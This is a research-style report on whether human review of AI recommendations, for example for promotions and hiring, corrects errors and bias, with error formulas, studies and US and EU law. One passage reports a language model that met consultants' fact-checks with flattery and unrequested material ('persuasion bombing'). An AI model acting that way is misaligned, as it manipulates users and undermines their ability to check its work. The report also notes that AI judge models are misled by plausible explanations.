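None of these experiments observed managers deciding about their own staff. The MIT Solve screeners came closest, because they made real selection decisions about written applications. The other findings come from paid online participants, lay people, medical students and physicians. Managers know the people they are judging, which should help them notice a false claim, but they may have less time and get less feedback than people in an experiment.

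### Language models as readers

Some researchers study how language models, rather than people, respond to explanations. Their results matter to an employer that has one model check another's recommendations, but are not evidence about managers.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In five experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played non-expert readers and made 2,730 judgements, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. In four of the experiments, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even though they came from a method that had scored highly for clarity and plausibility.

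In one experiment, the researchers sometimes swapped the explanation for one about a different week. The models' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the swapped one. Only the increase with the correct explanation was statistically significant, though the increase with the swapped one came close. Accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%. This suggests that the presence of an explanation raised confidence more than its content did. However, the increases were small, and another experiment found that explanations did not clearly raise confidence beyond the effect of the data they described.

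Explanations did more harm in the remaining experiment, in which Lukassen and colleagues made the forecasts unreliable by altering the past consumption figures. The models identified 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one. The explanations described the altered data accurately but presented the strange figures as if they made sense. A rationale could do the same with a rating that the employer had imported incorrectly. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation.

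*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 multimodal judges, which are models that assess other models' answers to questions involving both images and text. On average, an ordinary plausible explanation made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer, and a deliberately persuasive one had no greater effect. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. An employer could test its own checking model on the same cases with and without explanations before deciding whether to show them to the model.

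### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites several experiments in which people who received wrong advice with explanations from AI systems made worse decisions than they would have made alone. The paper suggests this happens because people mostly use mental shortcuts instead of analysing each explanation.

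Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a more hopeful account in 2023. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading-comprehension experiment in which participants could check the AI's work by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so it was unsurprising that participants simply accepted the answer. The 2023 experiments used mazes, where a good explanation could make spotting a wrong route much easier than finding the right one. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

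A simple version of the argument is that a person checks when:

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of missing an error > cost of checking

Suppose a manager thinks that 5% of recommendations are wrong and that missing an error would mean an hour of extra work for the manager. If checking always finds the error, a check is worth up to three minutes of the manager's time (0.05 × 60). The manager would not spend twenty minutes reading A's file, but might spend one minute comparing three claims with quotations from it. This calculation counts only the manager's time. A runner-up who loses a promotion because of the error is harmed much more, but that harm may not affect how carefully the manager checks.

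Several later results fit this argument. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, and the physicians could compare explanations with the images. At MIT Solve, rationales increased compliance on subjective criteria, where they gave screeners little they could verify. The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment mostly reused facts already on the screen, so they did not make it easier to tell whether a student would pass.

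But the time needed for checking cannot explain every result. When the AI was wrong, lay people in the skin study did worse with an explanation than with the recommendation alone. If the explanation had merely failed to make checking easier, they should have done about as well. A likely reason is that a fluent explanation also makes readers think an error is less likely. If the manager's estimate of the chance of an error falls from 5% to 1%, checking is worth only 36 seconds, and even the one-minute comparison no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation can therefore reduce checking even when it makes checking easier.

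People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In a 2025 working paper, the economist Alex Chan had participants act as loan officers and use an AI system's predictions of who would default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) quotes Harvard Business School's summary of the result, which is that people avoid evaluating an algorithm's rationale if it causes moral discomfort. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* contrasts this with the common assumption that people will seek out an explanation for an important decision.

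Making an explanation shorter or clearer does not remove the discomfort of checking it. A manager who opened an explanation and learned that a ranking depended on something unfair would have to challenge the ranking or knowingly approve it. If the explanation is behind an optional link, the manager can avoid that choice by not opening it. Chan's participants made loan decisions, so the experiment does not show how often managers would avoid explanations of personnel decisions.

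Asking the model to defend its advice can produce more persuasion instead of more evidence. State of AI summarises a field study of more than 70 Boston Consulting Group consultants, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in February 2026. When the consultants checked facts or pointed out inconsistencies, the language model tended to defend its original conclusion with flattery, extra comparisons and unrequested dashboards. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A manager who doubts the migration project would learn more by asking A about it than by asking the model whether it is sure.

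### Skill loss and contrastive explanations

Over several years, managers might learn from rationales or lose the ability to judge without them. In one documented case, accounting staff lost skills after years of using software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The loss became apparent only after the software was no longer available. An employer might similarly overlook its managers' loss of skill while its ranking system works and they approve the results.

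Survey evidence is also relevant, but only indirectly. *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study in which 319 knowledge workers gave more than 900 examples of using generative AI at work. Those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically. Despite the article's title, the survey did not measure skills before and after people started using AI. Some workers may also have had good reason to check less, for instance on routine tasks that the AI did well.

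According to the survey, automation can remove the everyday practice that people need for unusual cases. A promotion system could do this by handling the clear cases and leaving the near ties to managers, who would then have less practice when they make the hardest decisions.

Most rationales only give reasons for the system's choice. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one the person would probably have made. Suppose the system recommends A and predicts that the manager would choose the runner-up, who has been at the firm longer. Instead of just listing A's strengths, a contrastive explanation would show that length of service counts only up to the 24-month minimum and that A has higher ratings. This addresses the manager's likely mistake, so the manager may avoid it next time without help.

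In a 2025 experiment, people who received contrastive explanations improved their unaided decisions more than people who received ordinary ones, and were no less accurate when they had AI help. The experiment is more relevant to skill than most studies of explanations because it measured how well people decided without AI, but it did not follow managers over years of work.

The method depends on predicting the manager's choice correctly. A manager who already preferred A learns nothing from an explanation of why length of service should not decide the matter. The explanation also has to be correct. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, found a "misinformation effect" when wrong explanations accompanied correct advice. For example, if the rationale for a correct promotion credits the candidate with an invented project, a manager who learns from it may look for the wrong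 things in the next candidate.

An employer could check for skill loss each year by having managers review a few old cases without the system. Some of the files could contain a deliberate error, such as a project that no record supports. The employer would know whether each manager had found the error, even though nobody can say for certain who would have been the best team leader.

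## Whether human approval corrects errors and bias

A manager who follows a persuasive rationale too readily may still catch some of the system's mistakes, but human approval improves decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

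### What a reviewer does

"Human review" can refer to several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Employee A's promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Sees the recommendation, then confirms or rejects it | The head of department reads the rationale and clicks "approve" |
| Review on escalation | Sees only the cases that software flags | Nobody looks at A's case, because it passed the rule check |
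| Independent second judgement | Decides from the evidence before seeing the recommendation | The head compares A's file with the runner-up's, then opens the ranking |
| Human-in-command | Has authority to refuse, and nothing takes effect until this person records a decision | The promotion waits until the head acts |

Human-in-command determines who has the final say, and an employer can combine it with any of the other arrangements. It does not guarantee a careful check. The head of department who approved A's promotion after 50 seconds had full authority to refuse it, but still repeated the unsupported claim about the migration project.

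Escalation saves the most time, but it depends on software flagging the right cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a program that ranks hiring decisions by estimated bias and found that the top 5% would include 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% if reviewers picked cases at random. The test included no reviewers, so it did not measure how many harmful decisions they would correct. If reviewers corrected 40% of the harmful decisions they saw, they would correct 22% of the total (0.55 × 0.40).

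### When review reduces errors

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula gives the error rate after review:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, calls overriding an error a "corrective override" and overriding a correct output a "detrimental override".

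Human review can increase errors even when the reviewer is eight times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 40 errors but overturns 45 correct decisions, so the error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%.

Review reduces errors only if:

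*h* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The more accurate the system, the harder this condition is to meet:

| System's error rate | How many times larger *h* must be than *f* | Smallest useful *h* if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 12% |
| 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 2% | 49 | None, since it would exceed 100% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82.3% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7% and 19.8%, respectively.

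With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the formula gives a final error rate of about 29% for the very experienced radiologists and 38% for the inexperienced ones. Only the most experienced group did better than the 30% that would have resulted from accepting every suggestion, and only by about one percentage point. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not describe ordinary hospital work.

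Reviewers may also check a better system less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI system, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), more experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

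The formula gives every error the same weight, although wrongly denying someone a promotion may do more harm than wrongly granting one. It also does not account for a manager replacing one bad choice with another, which can happen when there are several candidates.

The formula also does not show who bears the errors. Suppose the system assesses equal numbers of men and women and makes mistakes equally often about both, but the reviewer overrides 60% of the errors about men and 20% of those about women. With *e* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the final error rate is 8.5% for men and 12.5% for women. The average is still 10.5%, but the reviewer has created a gap of four percentage points. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends testing whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others.

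### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased hiring recommendations or copy them. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific and analysed 1,526 scenarios completed by 528 participants. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview.

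Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which a participant chose this candidate. All the candidates were men. Their names and membership of student and heritage associations indicated their race.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good. The researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Participants had to choose three people, which meant taking two of one race and one of the other, so their choices revealed a racial preference.

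Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the average racial preferences of three embedding models, the kind Wilson and Caliskan audited in 2024, and also tested the reverse of those preferences. For severe bias, the system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Each participant first chose without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order.

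These are the results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% (one of each race) | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
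| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and other candidates about equally often. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs such as housekeeper, with a figure of about 85% under severe bias. A few of the differences between choices made with moderately biased recommendations and those made with neutral or no recommendations were not statistically significant.

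In the experiment, participants adopted the bias in the AI's recommendations. Whether they also amplified it depends on the baseline. They matched the recommendations' bias when it was moderate and softened it slightly when it was severe, so they did not amplify it by that measure. But the bias was amplified relative to their own choices without AI, as the disparity grew from almost nothing to a very large one.

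The four good candidates were equally qualified, which makes the racial effect clear but also made the recommendations easy to follow. A participant who couldn't choose between them lost nothing by using the AI's choice as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of a biased recommendation. The unqualified candidate didn't test this either, because the system never recommended him.

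The time limit may also have increased reliance. Wilson and colleagues set it at four minutes to allow about one minute for each qualified résumé, as in real screening. A manager choosing between A and one runner-up could take much longer. Participants also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern across many decisions.

Having a low opinion of the AI did not always stop people from following its biased recommendations. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

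Part of the experiment tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs.

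That result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how participants treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones, but no follow-up comparison between individual conditions was significant. The reported effect also concerns stereotypes about jobs in general, and does not show that people followed biased recommendations less. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

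### Why professionals followed less advice but were still biased by it

Professionals followed AI advice much less in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The HR professionals were hiring for a task of adding up numbers, and the bankers were lending money. The applicants were real people who had already completed these tasks, so the researchers could pay each professional according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

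One group of professionals worked without AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" program that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" program that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Both programs showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade.

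The Commission's accounts of the results seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the system was fair, which could give the impression that they often followed it.

The paper supports both statements. Participants were "equally likely" to follow the fair and generic programs, and they "largely ignored" both. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

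The grades still influenced decisions, so "ignored" is too strong. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the generic program favoured men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. People can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still take on some of its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

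Most participants would also have earned significantly more by following either program every time, which means many of their overrides made the outcome worse. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced them as much with AI as without it. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

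The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why participants in one followed the advice so much more closely. Wilson and colleagues used online volunteers and equally qualified candidates, while Gaudeul and colleagues used professionals and applicants who differed in age, education and other characteristics. Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants to state their preferences before seeing any advice. But in both studies, advice from a biased system led participants to make biased choices.

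Noticing the bias may help. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a hiring experiment with 260 people, in which about 60% did not notice that the recommendations were biased. According to Wilson and colleagues, people in that study relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. A manager who approves only a few promotions a year has little chance of noticing it. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend that someone monitor results across many decisions, in addition to the people who review individual cases.

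### Recruiters who narrowed a gender gap

Human review looks better in field data from Denmark. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could check or skip this list before they searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

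The table compares the selection rates for women and men:

| Source of the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top AI recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, in total | 0.85 |
| – their choices from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters partly corrected the system's preference for men when they chose from its list, and corrected more of it in their own searches. Their task was much closer to independent judgement than to sign-off, because they had to pick people from a long list and look for others, whereas a manager given a single recommendation can simply approve it.

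However, the study was not randomised. Recruiters decided when to check the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. It is also unclear how recruiters narrowed the gap, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been seeking more varied shortlists, perhaps without realising it.

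### Judging before seeing the advice

An employer can ask managers to record their own decisions before they see the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing AI advice and could then revise their answers, another saw the advice first, and a third worked without AI.

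Half of the advice matched an expert panel's answers, and half contained a deliberate, plausible mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer and were much less likely to copy the advice completely. When the advice was good, their odds were about 18% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. Yan cautions that the study was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well with good advice.

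This possible loss matters if most recommendations are right. Suppose managers who see the advice first decide correctly in 40% of cases when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. By Yan's estimates, judging first would change these figures to about 56% and 77%. It would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the recommendations were wrong. This threshold could be much lower, because the loss when the advice is right may be due to chance.

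The method also takes more time, because the manager has to read the files before making the first judgement. For A's promotion, the head of department would first compare A with the runner-up without seeing the ranking or the rationale. The record would then show whether the head preferred A before reading about the migration project.

### Warnings, training and time

Some experimental evidence supports attaching warnings to specific recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation.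 Each rating was the average of three other language models' judgements.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial combined general accuracy information with warnings about individual cases, so it cannot show which helped. A similar traffic light could flag A's migration project. It might be less useful against bias, because several models can favour the same group, and a biased recommendation would then get a green light.

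Less evidence supports general training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received advice without errors. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trained physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the problem.

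*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public. Training is one possible reason, but the groups differ in many other ways.

An employer could limit how many cases each manager reviews, to allow more time for each one. A manager with one hour to review forty promotions has only 90 seconds for each, while spending ten minutes on each would take almost seven hours. More time may not always help, since a manager could use it to look for reasons to agree with the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

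The effort needed to disagree with an AI suggestion may matter as much as the time available to review it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A promotion system that asks for a written reason only when a manager overrides its recommendation would create the same obstacle. The employer could ask for a reason whether the manager accepts or overrides the recommendation, or make both choices equally quick.

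### Whether a second reviewer helps

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* contains a compliance checklist for employers and software developers. One question in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether more than one person oversees each case. The review formula shows that the benefit depends on how the employer combines their judgements. The table assumes that the system is wrong 10% of the time, and that each reviewer independently overrides 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct decisions:

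| Arrangement | Errors overridden | Correct decisions overridden | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can override | 64% | 9.75% | 12.4% |
| Two reviewers, who must agree to override | 16% | 0.25% | 8.6% |

Adding a second reviewer makes the results worse if either person can override the system alone, because most of the system's decisions are correct and each now has two chances of being overturned. Requiring both reviewers to agree on an override reduces total errors but leaves 84% of the system's mistakes uncorrected. Hinov and Ivanova suggest two approvals for high-impact decisions, which would let either person block a promotion. That may suit an employer that considers a wrongful promotion much worse than a wrongful refusal, but more good candidates would be refused.

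Real reviewers are also unlikely to be independent. Two managers who read the same persuasive rationale may both fail to notice that it cites an invented project, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first approved it. Having them judge separately, before either sees the recommendation, would remove both influences, but they could still share a prejudice or rely on the same biased appraisals.

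### Planted errors and override rates

An employer needs estimates of *h* and *f* to use the formula. It can estimate *h* by planting known errors among the cases a manager reviews and counting how many the manager catches. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on AI and human knowledge, proposes the override rate on such errors as a research measure. The physician trials used planted errors this way but did not test whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert.

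A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one manager catches errors. If a manager catches 4 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Pooling results from many managers would give a more precise average. The employer would have to use invented or closed cases, or reveal each planted error before it affected a real promotion. Estimating *f* is harder, because the right choice for a promotion is rarely certain.

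Override rates are much easier to collect because they are already in the provenance record, but they can be misleading. In the earlier example, the reviewer overrode 8.5% of 1,000 decisions (40 errors and 45 correct decisions) and raised the error rate to 10.5%. Another reviewer could override the same number by correcting 85 of the 100 errors and leaving every correct decision alone, which would reduce the error rate to 1.5%. A target for overrides could therefore reward a manager for overturning good decisions.

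*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service firms by Hoffman and colleagues, in which hires were worse on average where managers made exceptions to hiring recommendations more often. Frequent exceptions are therefore worth investigating, though the study does not prove that they caused the worse hires. An exception rate close to zero is also worth investigating, because it could mean that the system is very good or that nobody is checking it.

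Comparing overrides with later results would be more informative. An employer could track the job performance of people promoted against the system's advice, though not of people the employer turned down. It could also compare override rates for different groups of employees.

### AI interviews with human decisions

Human decisions combined well with AI interviews in a large randomised trial. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

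Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants reported gender discrimination after AI interviews, compared with 5.98% after human ones.

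The AI interviews covered more of the required topics, and their transcripts had more of the features that predicted offers after human interviews. When recruiters assessed AI interviews, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test than when they had done the interview themselves.

The AI gathered evidence, and recruiters could assess it without a recommendation to follow. An employer could divide the work the same way for promotions. For instance, AI could collect each candidate's project records, and the manager could be asked to compare them before any system produces a ranking.

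The trial does not show that human approval corrected errors, because recruiters made the decision in every group and nobody tested the AI's decisions alone. The two main groups also differed in whether the interviewer made the decision. Recruiters assessed only the human interviews they had conducted themselves, so this difference could explain some of the improvement.

Technical faults affected 7% of AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that the technology currently suits structured jobs with many applicants, which would exclude most promotions. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the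 study ended.

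## What the law counts as real human review

The department head who approved Employee A's promotion after 50 seconds had full authority to refuse it. Under New York City's audit law, an employer can avoid an audit if a manager rather than the tool plays the predominant role in the decision. Under newer rules in Colorado, California and the European Union, the employer may also have to show what the manager did.

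### The rules and their start dates

Colorado's governor signed a new law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026. It is narrower than the 2024 law it replaced and focuses on transparency, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. It protects employees and job applicants, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

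The Act left many details to the state's attorney general, whose office published draft rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The attorney general adopted a revised version on 19 November. The rules were not yet final on 3 December, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted text.

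A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Staney reports that a court order bars Colorado from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. The Act still takes effect on 1 January, so employers have to prepare without knowing when the state could penalise them.

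California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's Act has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits.

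In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and promotion. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027. The current text of the Act gives the date that applies.

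### When a recommendation counts as influencing a decision

Colorado's Act covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring candidates. An employer can record whether a manager saw a score, but nobody can observe directly whether the score changed the manager's mind.

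The adopted rules place the burden of proof on the employer. Staney reports that they presume an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence.

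The attorney general's office changed the test as it revised the rules. The August draft offered two standards. Under the one with the higher threshold, which would cover fewer tools, an output could count as trivial if independent factors played a "significantly larger role", according to the law firm Ogletree. The October draft adopted that standard, but its presumption applied only when the decision was consistent with the output.

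The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this condition confuses correlation with causation (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Crenshaw argues that a trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, while one who disagreed would not, and that this would weaken employers' incentive to have people review decisions at all.

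The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not require the decision to match the output. That removes the penalty for agreeing with an accurate tool, but it also extends the presumption to managers who reject the tool's advice. Their employers can use the disagreement as evidence that the tool did not influence the decision.

The MIT Solve experiment supports part of the Chamber's argument. Screeners who worked without AI often made the same decision as GPT-4, so agreement alone is weak evidence of influence. But screeners who saw the recommendations agreed more often, so some of them must have changed their decisions, though nobody could tell which. A presumption is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, because the employer is better placed than a rejected candidate to record how the manager decided.

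#### Tools that may fall outside Colorado's Act

Colorado's Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* calls this a helpful exception for employers. An employer using the Sofia design might argue that the language model is only a drafting tool because it writes the rationale after the decision core has ranked the candidates, but that argument would not exempt the ranking.

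The exception matters more if a model summarises the files of A and the runner-up without ranking them. Such a tool could fall outside the Act even if it described A's achievements vividly and gave the runner-up one sentence. The slanted summary could still affect the manager's choice, though it contains no score or recommendation.

The Act also excludes general-purpose chatbots, but only if they are not marketed, configured or intended for important decisions about people and their terms prohibit that use. If a manager asks ChatGPT whom to promote, whether the Act applies could therefore depend on OpenAI's terms and on whether the manager's own intention counts. Such requests are common, if the vendor polls on managers' use of chatbots are even roughly right.

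The Chamber also wanted an exception for software that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as the eligibility check that A has at least 24 months in post. The argument for this is that the software makes no judgement of its own. However, a fixed rule can still exclude people unfairly, as in the earlier example of a clock that restarts after maternity leave.

#### California and the EU

California's rules apply only if a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool does not do this if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output and any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A manager could meet all three conditions and still give the tool's output considerable weight. That decision would fall outside California's rules but could still be covered in Colorado.

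GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Read literally, the word "solely" might let an employer avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every recommendation.

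The EU's highest court limited that argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank then refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score by saying it had not decided anything, and the bank might be unable to explain it.

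The ruling does not settle A's case, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while A's employer may run its own ranking system. The two cases would be more alike if an outside vendor ranked the candidates and the head of department almost always followed its ranking.

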